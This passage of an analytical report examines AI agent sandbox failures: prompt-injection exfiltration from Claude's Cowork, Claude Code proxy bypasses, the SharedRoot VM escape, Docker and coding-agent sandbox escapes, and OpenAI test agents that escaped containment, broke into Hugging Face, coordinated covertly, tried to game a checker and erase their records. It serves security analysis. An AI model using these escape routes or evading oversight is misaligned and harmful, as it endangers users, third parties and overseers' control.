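The post calls the approved-domain case a "risk we missed" and credits an outside disclosure, but it omits a report of the same problem in another product months earlier. On 25 October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told Anthropic that hidden instructions could make claude.ai upload a user's data to an attacker's account through the same file service. *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, in SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic closed the report because it considered this a model safety issue and not a security vulnerability. The closure came an hour after he submitted the report, according to Rehberger's account in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025). Five days later the company told him that such problems were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error.

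Cowork launched about eleven weeks after that first report, with the same route still open. Two days later, PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security risks, demonstrated the attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Willison (2026) linked to it on 14 January. On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

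Anthropic therefore knew about the weakness before it launched Cowork, even if the engineers who designed Cowork did not. The reason it gave for closing the first report may help explain the delay. If the failure was the model's, the remedy was a model better at refusing, rather than the better allowlist rule that Anthropic eventually chose.

Rehberger had an early success, but Claude then began to refuse his instructions and he had to disguise them. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for its main demonstration. In a separate test, it also got Opus 4.5 to send out customer records, although that model was known to be better at resisting injections. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

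Claude.ai used gVisor and Cowork used a hypervisor, but the data left both products by the same route, without an attack on gVisor or the hypervisor. A company that spent its security budget replacing one with the other would have gained no protection against this attack.

### Monitoring software that could not look inside

The last problem in the post involved no attacker. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to look for signs of an intrusion. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software couldn't inspect it. EDR on the host can detect that a virtual machine is running, but the isolation that contains the agent also prevents EDR from monitoring activity inside the machine.

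The hypervisor worked as designed, but it weakened another layer of defence. Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators export records of Cowork's activity, which are less useful than live monitoring because they arrive after the event. Administrators must also set up the export themselves. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* states that "No data flows by default." For a time, the company's audit logs did not cover Cowork, but by October 2026 its Compliance API, which gives customers an audit trail of their employees' use of Claude, did. EDR still can't inspect the local virtual machine, or cloud sessions, which don't run on the customer's computers.

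This blind spot also limits what the rest of the post can prove, because the customer's EDR would have no record of it if an agent looked for a way out of its virtual machine.

### Did the hardened primitives hold?

Anthropic's engineers conclude that "the standard primitives held while our own work around them exposed flaws". The incidents they describe are consistent with this but hardly test it. The hostile project settings ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the phishing exercise, Claude did what its user had asked, and Cowork's files left through a permitted connection. None of these attacks had to get through a hypervisor, gVisor or seccomp, just as the attacker in the freight company's case never needed to break the hypervisor.

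Anthropic published no count of attacks on any layer, so its record does not show how hard anyone tried to break the primitives. Its broader argument is that these primitives have "survived more adversarial attention than anything you'll build". That is a good argument, but it rests on their history in other companies' systems rather than Anthropic's experience with its own products.

The engineers mention that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, which seems at odds with the post's conclusion, but they don't identify the sandbox or explain how the models got out. A loose setting or a custom component may have been at fault, and the escape may have happened in an internal experiment rather than in one of the three products. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the escape is evidence against the primitives.

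The way people report flaws also makes the primitives look more reliable. People who find a flaw in Claude Code's settings loader report it to Anthropic, but people who find one in Apple's hypervisor or the Linux kernel would normally report it to Apple or the kernel's developers. Anthropic's list of reports would therefore contain mostly flaws in its own code even if both kinds of component failed equally often.

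The post still deserves considerable weight. Anthropic knows which component it had to repair, while outsiders often have to guess, and it describes an internal exercise that nobody else would have heard about. It also identifies its own proxy as the part that failed, which a company would not invent to make itself look good. Willison (2026) called the post a "fantastic overview" of Anthropic's sandboxing.

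The post covers only one company, though, and that company chose which incidents to include. The omissions do not seem to protect its custom components. The post leaves out Rehberger's report and two ways around Claude Code's network proxy that Lyons (2026) had described earlier that month in *Even Claude agrees*. Including them would have made the custom code look worse and strengthened the engineers' conclusion, but it would also have made the company look slower to respond.

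The record also includes only the failures that somebody has noticed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude got into the real systems of three outside organisations, although it had been told that it had no internet access. The earliest incidents dated from April, before the May post, but Anthropic found them only in July. An outside partner's test environment had been misconfigured with an open connection, so Claude did not have to break any isolation. Neither Anthropic nor the partner had known about the connection, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions. The incidents do not contradict the post's conclusion, because this environment was not one of the three products it covered,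 but they show that a boundary can fail for about three months before anyone at Anthropic finds out.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) provided better evidence on the primitives. The company used automated monitors to check transcripts of recent internal tests of unreleased models for escapes. In tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the monitors found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach unauthorized outside resources. They did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Some of the tests were cybersecurity tests, which encourage models to probe their surroundings and work around obstacles, so the boundary probably faced more pressure than in ordinary use. But Anthropic did not report how many runs it had checked, how many times a model tried to escape,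 or how often its monitors would miss a successful attempt.

The May post came before the kernel and hypervisor flaws of summer 2026, and before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a zero-day. Anthropic later acknowledged that its own evaluations had largely depended on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By then it was no longer relying on the primitives' past record. It moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and expanded a programme in which unreleased models try to break out of its virtualisation software so that engineers can fix the flaws they find.

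## Flaws outside researchers found in agent sandboxes

Outside researchers offer a partial check on Anthropic's account, because they choose their own targets and can publish what a company leaves out. In 2025 and 2026 they reported flaws in sandboxes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Docker and the AI coding tool maker Cursor. Most of the flaws were in the code around an isolation mechanism, such as traffic filters and file sharing, but the best-known case began with a flaw in the Linux kernel.

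### Two holes in Claude Code's network filter

Claude Code's egress proxy runs on the user's machine and is part of sandbox-runtime, a library that Anthropic wrote and released as open source. Both flaws that Lyons described in May 2026 were in this library.

The first flaw affected users who wanted to block all network access. Anthropic's documentation said an empty allowlist would do this, but the code started the proxy and restricted the network only if the list had at least one entry. A list with a single entry worked as intended, but with an empty list the sandbox applied no network restrictions, so the code inside could contact any server.

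SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025 and that Anthropic shipped the fix to Claude Code users on 26 November. The setting was therefore unsafe for 37 days. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of only 1.8 out of 10. That seems low for a fault that switched off the whole network boundary, even if it affected only one setting. Docker later gave a score of 5.7 to a flaw in its own sandbox that let data leak only through name lookups. Such scores are a poor basis for comparing different makers' sandboxes.

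The second flaw arose because the proxy and the operating system interpreted the same hostname differently. A specially formed hostname matched an address on the proxy's allowlist, but the operating system interpreted it as a different address and connected there. Aonan Guan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, says it had been present since the sandbox's release in October.

Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90, in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own security team had already found the flaw, published a fix in the library's public code on 27 March and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan's report arrived on 3 April, and Anthropic marked it as a duplicate. Anthropic's dates are more specific, and anyone can check the public code change, so 31 March is the better date. If the fix shipped then, the flaw lasted 162 days, and every version of the sandbox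 released in its first five months had at least one flaw in its network filter.

The five-month lifetime does not show that Anthropic finds its flaws faster than developers of older software, where Alexopoulos and colleagues found an average lifetime of four years. A product released in October cannot contain a four-year-old flaw the following March. Anthropic's own staff did find the second flaw first, which counts in the company's favour.

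Anthropic was less forthcoming with its users. It assigned the first flaw's CVE to the library instead of Claude Code, and the second flaw received no CVE, so anyone who searched a vulnerability database for Claude Code would have found neither. The release notes for the first fix mentioned only a change to how the proxy looked up names, and Guan complained that the release notes did not mention the second flaw. Most users would have received both fixes through automatic updates. But a team that had relied on the empty list had no way to learn that its sandbox had been open for five weeks, so it had no reason to check its records or replace its passwords.

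An attacker can exploit either flaw only after getting hostile commands to run inside the sandbox. Guan had shown one way to do that. In an attack called Comment and Control, Guan and other researchers hijacked AI agents made by Anthropic, Google and the code-hosting site GitHub by writing instructions into GitHub comments and the titles of proposed changes. A network filter is supposed to contain an agent hijacked this way.

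### SharedRoot

On 23 July 2026 the security firm Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, the attack in which Cowork's agent took control of its virtual machine and then reached files all over the host Mac, all without a permission prompt. Oren Yomtov, one of the firm's researchers, said the team connected one folder to a new session, "sent one short message, and watched the agent escape the sandbox".

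The attack combined a flaw in the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine with a risky choice about which files the machine could reach. The kernel flaw, CVE-2026-46331, was in code that manages network traffic. Like Dirty Cow, it involved copy-on-write, a technique that lets programs share one copy of some data until one of them changes it. The kernel calculated how much data to copy before it had determined how much a program would change, so a change could also alter data that other programs were still using. According to SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), a privileged Cowork helper program then helped turn this flaw into root access.

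On its own, that would have given the attacker the virtual machine and the one folder the user had connected. But Cowork also shared the Mac's whole filesystem with the virtual machine, with write access. Only root was supposed to be able to use this share. Once the agent had root, it could read and change anything the logged-in user could, including passwords and keys for other systems.

The attack didn't need to break Apple's hypervisor, which shared the files Cowork had told it to share. But the Linux kernel, a hardened component, did fail, so SharedRoot is a counterexample to any broad claim that only custom components break.

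Even so, the share seems the more serious mistake. One of the main reasons to use a virtual machine is to keep the host safe after an attacker takes over the kernel inside. Cowork's share removed that protection, because only the virtual machine's Linux kernel kept the agent from the Mac's files. A patch fixes one kernel flaw, but people will find others. If Cowork had shared only the connected folder, no flaw in that kernel would have exposed the rest of the Mac by this route.

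In May, Anthropic had written that, apart from the shared folders, "nothing else on the host is visible". That may have been true for the ordinary account in which the agent ran, but it was not true for root. Anthropic also wrote in the post that it had kept the protections inside the virtual machine minimal because it was relying mainly on the outer layers, but the outer layer did not block access to any files. Anthropic was describing Cowork's first version and may have widened the share later, but a customer who read the post in July would still have had a mistaken idea of what a compromised agent could reach.

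Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label for reports that contain useful information but don't require a fix. It regarded the researchers' proposals as defence in depth, meaning extra layers of protection rather than the repair of a vulnerability. That is fair for some of the proposals, such as blocking kernel features that Cowork doesn't need, and Anthropic did not write the flawed kernel code. But only Anthropic could narrow the share in the product, and without the share the attack would have stopped at the connected folder.

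The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoided the problem for most people. The Next Web reported that people who still ran it locally remained exposed unless they tightened the settings themselves. Few of the office workers Anthropic designed Cowork for could make the recommended changes, which include restricting how programs in the virtual machine can create separate user environments.

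How long SharedRoot was possible is unclear because the researchers did not identify the range of affected Cowork versions. They estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. According to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*, Linux developers patched the kernel flaw in mid-June, about five weeks before the disclosure. Even so, Anthropic may have had no finished patch to install if Cowork's virtual machine runs Ubuntu on Mac, as it does on Windows. On 21 July, Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, still listed several of its kernels as vulnerable or awaiting a fix.

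SharedRoot has no CVE of its own, so vulnerability databases list only the kernel flaw. Anyone who counts CVEs will record this attack as a failure of Linux and miss the file share. Anthropic's own list of reports probably makes its custom code look worse than it is, but in this case a CVE count would make that code look better than it is.

### Attacks that begin on the user's computer

Two other reports about Cowork assume that the attacker is already running code on the victim's computer. In the first, the security company Armadin examined the Windows version, in which a custom service on the host starts programs inside the virtual machine for Cowork. The service checked that each request came from software with Anthropic's digital signature, but it did not check the contents of the request. Armadin ran its own code inside a signed Anthropic program and could then obtain root in the virtual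 machine and turn off the network restrictions.

SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Armadin submitted its findings on 20 March. Anthropic rejected them four days later, arguing that the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. Anthropic has a good case. The "full sandbox escape" led from one session into the rest of the virtual machine, not out to the host, where the attacker already was. Someone who can run programs as the user can usually read the user's files without using Cowork.

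The attacker gains a place to hide from endpoint detection software. Armadin pointed out that local virtual machines used to be a tool for developers, whereas Cowork puts them on the computers of people who aren't developers. The service also had a clear design fault, whatever its severity. It relied on each client to stay within its own session and did nothing to enforce this.

The second report concerns the Mac version. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026), Cowork checked that the disk image for its virtual machine existed and had the right version marker, but not whether anyone had altered it. An attacker running code as the user could change the image, and Cowork would use the altered version every time it started. Anthropic rejected Armadin's report because that attack also required running code as the user, but this flaw has a CVE because an outside group, Austin Hackers Anonymous,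 issued one.

### Flaws around other virtual machines

Docker, which makes widely used software for packaging and running programs, sells Docker Sandboxes, which runs agents in small virtual machines. The stack.watch page *Docker Sandboxes* lists twelve vulnerabilities published between June and November 2026, with an average severity of 6.6. They fall into five groups.

| Where the flaw was | Number | General cause | Severity |
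|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing, copying and unpacking files | 4 | Code followed a link out of the permitted folder, or did not fully apply a read-only rule | 5.7 to 9.4 |
| Network rules | 3 | A rule did not cover some kinds of traffic, or lapsed after a restart or other change | 2.4 to 5.7 |
| Handling of credentials | 2 | The proxy did not recognise some credentials, or some spellings of a hostname | 5.9 to 6.7 |
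| Configuration and stored state | 2 | Software on the host trusted files that an attacker could change | 7.1 to 7.3 |
| Socket relay | 1 | A location could change between the check and the connection | 8.7 |

The socket relay lets programs in the virtual machine talk to services on the host. It checked that a connection's path led inside the shared folder, then looked up the path again when it connected. Hostile code could change where the path led between those two steps and reach a service outside the folder. Several of the file-sharing flaws also involved links that led somewhere unexpected. Anthropic's engineers had warned other developers about the same mistake, which suggests that it is easy to make even for people who know about it.

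None of the twelve flaws was in the core of the hypervisor. The most severe, rated 9.4, came closest. It was in the host program that serves shared files to the virtual machine. That program runs with the same rights as the software managing the virtual machine, and anyone who counts it as part of the hypervisor could fairly say that a hypervisor failed. gVisor's developers had warned about this kind of supporting code.

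Judging by their descriptions, all twelve flaws were logic errors, which Rust's memory-safety protections would not have prevented. The kernel flaw behind SharedRoot was a memory-safety error, so old and new components failed in different ways, at least in these cases. To avoid flaws like Docker's, a team needs people to examine the code's assumptions about names, paths and permissions.

One of the credential flaws closely resembles Cowork's approved-domain incident. Docker's proxy adds the user's real credentials to outgoing requests so that the agent never has to hold them. It was supposed to remove any other credentials, but missed those with values it didn't recognise. Code in the sandbox could therefore send data to an attacker's account at a service the user had approved. Unlike Cowork's original allowlist, Docker's proxy was meant to control whose account received the data, but it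 did so incorrectly. Anthropic's repaired proxy uses a safer rule, refusing every request that lacks the right token.

In the other credential flaw, one part of Docker's software distinguished between capital and small letters in a hostname, while the part that directed the traffic did not. As in Claude Code's second flaw, the security check and the connection handled the same name differently. The two companies wrote their proxies separately but made similar mistakes. Independent teams writing new filters are apparently likely to repeat each other's errors, which is the main reason to prefer a filter that others have already tested.

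Docker's flaws also appeared at different times as the product changed. Lutra Security's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) describes an allowlist that covered web traffic but not DNS lookups, so data could leave inside the lookups. This flaw lasted from version 0.13.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.33.0. Lutra Security's *Docker Sandboxes read-only runtime mount writable through its shared-export alias* (2026) describes a later flaw, in versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0, that let the agent write to folders the user had attached as read-only.

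Docker assigned CVEs to these two flaws itself and says in its records that it treats everything inside the sandbox as untrusted. That policy makes Docker look worse in a count of vulnerabilities. Docker would probably have assigned a CVE to a file share like Cowork's, and Anthropic might have classified several of Docker's twelve CVEs as suggestions for hardening.

Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine, had a similar flaw, although it was not built for AI agents. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.2. In one configuration, Kata ran its file-sharing service on the host with full administrator rights and turned off both the service's own sandbox and its seccomp filter. An attacker with root inside the virtual machine could send requests straight to the service, make it act outside the shared folder, and take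 control of the host. The project fixed the flaw in version 3.31.0, and the record appeared in August 2026. The record doesn't show how old the flaw is, because it doesn't identify the change that introduced it.

Kata's failure weakens the idea that AI companies are unusually careless. Its earliest listed versions predate today's coding agents, and its developers specialise in isolation, yet their virtual machines also failed where files pass in and out. The seccomp filter might have limited the damage, but Kata had switched it off. A count of seccomp's own vulnerabilities would not include this failure, because the filter wasn't running.

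### Sandboxes that can ask for help

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports on several months of testing for the security company Pillar. The researchers escaped or bypassed the sandboxes of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could get past the sandbox without breaking it, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run or accept as safe.

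The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports seven findings with four kinds of cause. The first is a list of forbidden actions that can't cover everything an operating system allows. The second is a project file that looks like settings but effectively contains commands, much like the hooks that Claude Code ran before users had agreed to trust a folder. The third is an agent that treated a command as safe because of its name, even though its options made it dangerous. The fourth is a sandbox that let the agent reach a powerful program on the same computer.

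Docker's list contains a later example of settings that act as commands. Until version 0.50.0, published in November, the host could run a program named in a project's settings for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. An agent allowed to edit those settings could choose a program to run outside its virtual machine. A hypervisor does not prevent this, because the user's computer starts the program.

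The protection a hardened component gives depends heavily on the rules a developer writes for it. Antigravity, for example, used Seatbelt, the macOS isolation feature that Claude Code also uses, but its rules allowed everything by default and blocked only specific actions. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI blocked everything they did not explicitly allow. That closed the routes Pillar had used against Antigravity, so its researchers looked for another.

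Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, describes a sandbox escape through Docker Desktop, a program that many developers have on their Macs. Its background service runs outside the agent's sandbox and can reach the user's whole home folder. The sandboxes stopped an agent from writing outside its project but let it send requests to Docker Desktop to do so. Seatbelt correctly restricted the agent's own actions but had no control over Docker Desktop's. The attack worked on all three products when the user had turned on network access for the agent.

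Lisichkin sent nearly the same finding to all three makers, and each judged it differently. Cursor treated it as a high-severity vulnerability, fixed it and published an advisory. OpenAI agreed that Codex was not meant to behave this way and paid a reward, but classed the report as informational and declined to issue a CVE. It argued that the attack depended on the user's configuration, because its network proxy blocks access to such local services unless the user allows it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

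Cursor accepted the problem as a fault in its product, OpenAI saw it as closer to a misconfiguration, and the Gemini CLI team saw it as a known limit of the design. OpenAI is right that the danger is smaller if it arises only after a user changes a setting. But Lisichkin reports that the attack worked on Codex once network access was on. This is likely because turning on the network in Codex does not by itself turn on the proxy, so the protection OpenAI described may not have been running.

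Cursor's answer is the most convincing. People turn on network access so that an agent can download software libraries, and they would not expect this to give the agent access to their home folder. A warning in the documentation helps those who read it, but it doesn't change what the agent can reach. The disagreement also matters for anyone comparing the three products, because a vulnerability database would list a high-severity flaw for the product whose maker fixed it and nothing for the other two.

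### Which flaws come to light

Published disclosures are good evidence that a flaw existed and of what caused it, but much weaker evidence of how often each kind of component fails, because researchers do not pick their targets at random. Anyone can read the source code of Claude Code's network library, and testing a coding agent takes little more than a laptop and a subscription. Finding a way out of a modern hypervisor takes rarer skills and usually far more time. If researchers spent a hundred hours on agent software for every hour on hypervisors, we would expect most of their findings to be in agent software even if both were equally weak.

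Outside researchers also prefer well-known products. Lyons says Guan has hunted for bugs in nearly every AI system available. A flaw in Claude or Codex attracts far more press than the same flaw in an obscure tool, and some of the researchers have a commercial interest in that attention. Pillar sells security for AI systems, and Armadin is developing an AI-driven platform for simulating attacks. These incentives help explain why so many of the findings concern the same few products. They are no reason to doubt the findings, many of which the products' makers confirmed or fixed.

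Researchers rarely publish failed attacks. A team that attacks gVisor for a month without finding a flaw has little to announce, although its failure would be useful evidence that gVisor is strong. Without a record of failed attacks, nobody can work out what share of attacks on each component succeeds.

A demonstration is also easy to mistake for an attack on real users. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of SharedRoot outside the researchers' own test, but an AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files*, classifies it as a realised incident that caused harm. A count of incidents from that database would include this case, even though the only Mac known to be affected was the researchers' own.

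Some of this bias matters less to a company that wants to protect itself, since attackers also look for easy ways into popular products. If outside researchers keep getting past a proxy or a file share, attackers probably can too, and the company should fix it whether or not the hypervisor underneath is stronger.

Outsiders can also inspect software on their own computers much more closely than software in a company's data centre. Accomplish AI could examine how Cowork's local virtual machine shared files with the Mac, but a customer can't examine the host side of a cloud session in the same way. Now that Cowork runs in the cloud by default, outsiders will probably report fewer flaws in its boundary, even if the new boundary has just as many.

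## The July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Security researchers usually stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, but these agents kept going for days, trying one part of the boundary after another. This makes the incident better evidence than most demonstrations for judging which parts fail under sustained attack.

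OpenAI published the fullest account in August, a technical report with a dated list of events. Hugging Face, the victim, first published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), then on 27 July a technical timeline, which Willison (2026) summarised. The main outside check is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked, so almost everything known about which parts failed inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. They also delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

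### From a message board to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

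They had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Artifactory keeps copies of packages and fetches any it lacks from the internet.

Agents had been misusing the server since the spring, while OpenAI was still training its models. On 8 May an agent received a task that depended on files it couldn't download. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, but the attempt left a file on the server. Four days later another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a missing file, and others soon began posting notes too. On 26 May agents used Artifactory to contact outside websites. A team at OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time, but the misuse continued.

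Agents took administrative control of Artifactory on 26 June and overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the takeover while dealing with the outage. It rebuilt the server, closed the known route to administrative control and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the new server had gone online.

About 1,200 agents then joined a new message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Wijk and colleagues. Many had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, but they believed that a checker would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked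 Hugging Face mainly to learn how this checker worked, although OpenAI wasn't running one.

On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. Early the next day agents made Hugging Face's servers return internal files, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on those servers. Within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure.

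Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. OpenAI learned of its own role on 20 July, when it warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion.

### The package server

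Artifactory was the agents' main way out, and they exploited several flaws in it. Some let a user make the server send requests to places it should not have contacted. The flaw behind the June takeover was in the code that renews access tokens. That code did not check a signature properly, so it gave an ordinary user an administrator's token. On 13 July, agents used another flaw, in the handling of packages for the Ruby programming language, to run their own code on the server.

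JFrog published one security advisory for Artifactory between September 2024 and mid-July 2026. It then published 13 on 27 July and 30 more in August. Those 43 are more than twice the 20 it had listed over the previous four and a half years. Many of the flaws affected every version line JFrog was still patching, so they probably predated the newest release.

The count shows that years of commercial use had not removed flaws that determined attackers could find. It does not prove that Artifactory was worse than similar products, because Brady and colleagues' model predicts such a burst when a better search method is applied to a program. The Ruby flaw arose because the server rebuilt program objects from user-supplied data, and JFrog had published an advisory about the same general mistake in 2022.

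OpenAI was also using Artifactory in an unusual way, as a boundary between its test environment and the internet. Companies mostly provide Artifactory to employees and build systems that they trust to some degree, and it normally fetches things from the internet for them. A flaw in the rules about what it fetches matters less in an office where people can browse the web anyway, but here it removed the boundary around the test environment.

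OpenAI's own choices made matters worse. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential, and in May agents used it to post messages without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI's report states that the sharing was deliberate, although JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes an upload credential "left behind", which sounds like an oversight. After OpenAI withdrew the credential in early July, agents wrote messages in the names of folders in the server's cache, which required only the permissions needed to install packages. Withdrawing the credential could not isolate the agents from one another because Artifactory was never designed to hide one user's activity from another.

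Allowing anonymous access may have contributed to the intrusion. ToolsLib (2026) reports that, according to JFrog's release notes, several of the flaws could together allow a critical attack when anonymous access is on. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI's report doesn't state which setting OpenAI used, but it mentions parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. If anonymous access was on, a misconfiguration was partly responsible. Whether there was a misconfiguration is uncertain, because JFrog disclosed in August that some versions could issue an anonymous user's token even when the setting was off.

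The record gives little support to JFrog's argument that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. JFrog points out that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but the agents had held administrative control for nine days before OpenAI noticed, and after the rebuild they needed less than two days to find another way out. Fast repairs also help most when few flaws remain, and on 28 August, after a month of heavy repairs, JFrog disclosed the only one of the 43 flaws that it rated critical. That flaw could let anyone able to reach the server become its administrator.

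### The layers around the agents

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated group of processes that shares a kernel with other software on the same machine. The container ran inside a virtual machine. On 9 July an agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its container, and a second agent independently did the same that night.

OpenAI doesn't explain how the two agents escaped their containers. They may have exploited a careless setting or a flaw in the kernel or in the software that manages containers, and a different component would be at fault in each case. The report also leaves open whether other agents' containers shared the same virtual machine, which would determine how much the two agents gained. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that hacked out of their containers and replaced part of the system that ran their commands, but do not connect this with the events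 of 9 July.

OpenAI reports no case of an agent breaking through a hypervisor, but it doesn't report whether any agent tried.

The evidence for the network controls is better. The second agent, which had full control of its virtual machine, tried to reach the internet directly, but the controls blocked it and it had to go through Artifactory instead. OpenAI does not describe how these controls were built, so outsiders can't tell whether a mature firewall or custom code stopped the agent.

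Agents did get out through a different filter in May. Some of OpenAI's workloads could read web pages through WebCache, a service that appears to be OpenAI's own. Agents used it to create repositories on Hugging Face and set up a small relay program there, which they used to reach other sites. As with Cowork's allowlist, access to a useful site also allowed sending data to it. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode contributed to the July intrusion.

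The clearest failure of a long-hardened component came on 19 July, after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face. Agents that could already run code in Artifactory broke out of its container through CVE-2026-53362, a known flaw in the Linux kernel. The flaw let the kernel write past the end of the memory set aside for a network packet. According to the finder's announcement on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), it affects Linux from version 6.1, and an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. Version 6.1 came out in December 2022, so the flaw was about three and a half years old, close to the four-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found.

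NIST's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) dates the public record to 4 July, 15 days before the agents used the flaw. The finder had also submitted a working demonstration by then, according to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*. OpenAI appears to have missed a patch, though it may have had less time to install one than these dates suggest. The finder warned the makers of Linux distributions privately and posted the public announcement only on 20 July, a day after the agents used the flaw. Kernel developers normally fix a flaw before they publish its record, but OpenAI's Linux supplier may not have packaged the fix by 19 July.

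AI Analytics' *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) records that the US government did not add the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities until 27 August. A company that waited for that listing before patching would have been 39 days behind the agents.

The kernel flaw gave the agents control of one machine, and overly broad permissions on some service accounts, which programs use to identify themselves, helped them gain control of a whole cluster. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports these excess permissions, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The break-in at Hugging Face was already over, so the kernel flaw was not one of its causes.

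### Hugging Face and Modal

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them. The agents uploaded malicious datasets that exploited flaws in the preview service. One flaw made the service return files from its own server, and another made it run commands hidden in a dataset's configuration. Claude Code's settings loader had failed in a similar way when it acted on commands in a stranger's project files.

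The preview service was part of Hugging Face's product, not a safeguard, but the defences around it were too weak to contain the damage. The agents collected credentials from one compromised worker and used excessive permissions to reach other systems. Tighter permissions stopped some of the agents. One agent with a single machine's credentials tried to list resources across the cluster and read its secrets, but the system denied it access.

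Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of the actions to 11 July, about one every 11 seconds. A failed attempt sets an agent back very little, so a defence that stops most attempts may only delay the one that works.

The incident doesn't quite support Willison's conclusion that the best models without guardrails "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". In the week that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents worked hard to trick the scoring system and to erase evidence from their earlier records, but apparently failed at both.

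The agents ran much of the attack from a computer at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers had put an application there that anyone could use without logging in, and the agents exploited it to gain root access inside the customer's container. Modal says its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", and OpenAI's report agrees. But the container already gave the agents the open internet access they were seeking, so they had little reason to attack Modal's isolation.

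### Safeguards that were off, and alarms that were on

OpenAI's production classifiers were switched off, so the incident provides no miss rate for them. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. A classifier that blocks hacking would also have blocked the hacking that ExploitGym requires. OpenAI could still have used a monitor that raised alarms without blocking anything, which would not have affected the scores.

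On 27 June, a day after the agents took control of Artifactory, one of OpenAI's conventional security tools detected an agent scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call responders misjudged these findings and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 19 July, the same kind of monitoring raised the alarm again at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read the 956 secrets and broke out of Artifactory's container.

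Since the incident, OpenAI has used past transcripts and new experiments to test what its model-based safeguards would have done. These safeguards were not protecting anything in July.

| Safeguard tested afterwards | OpenAI's finding | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
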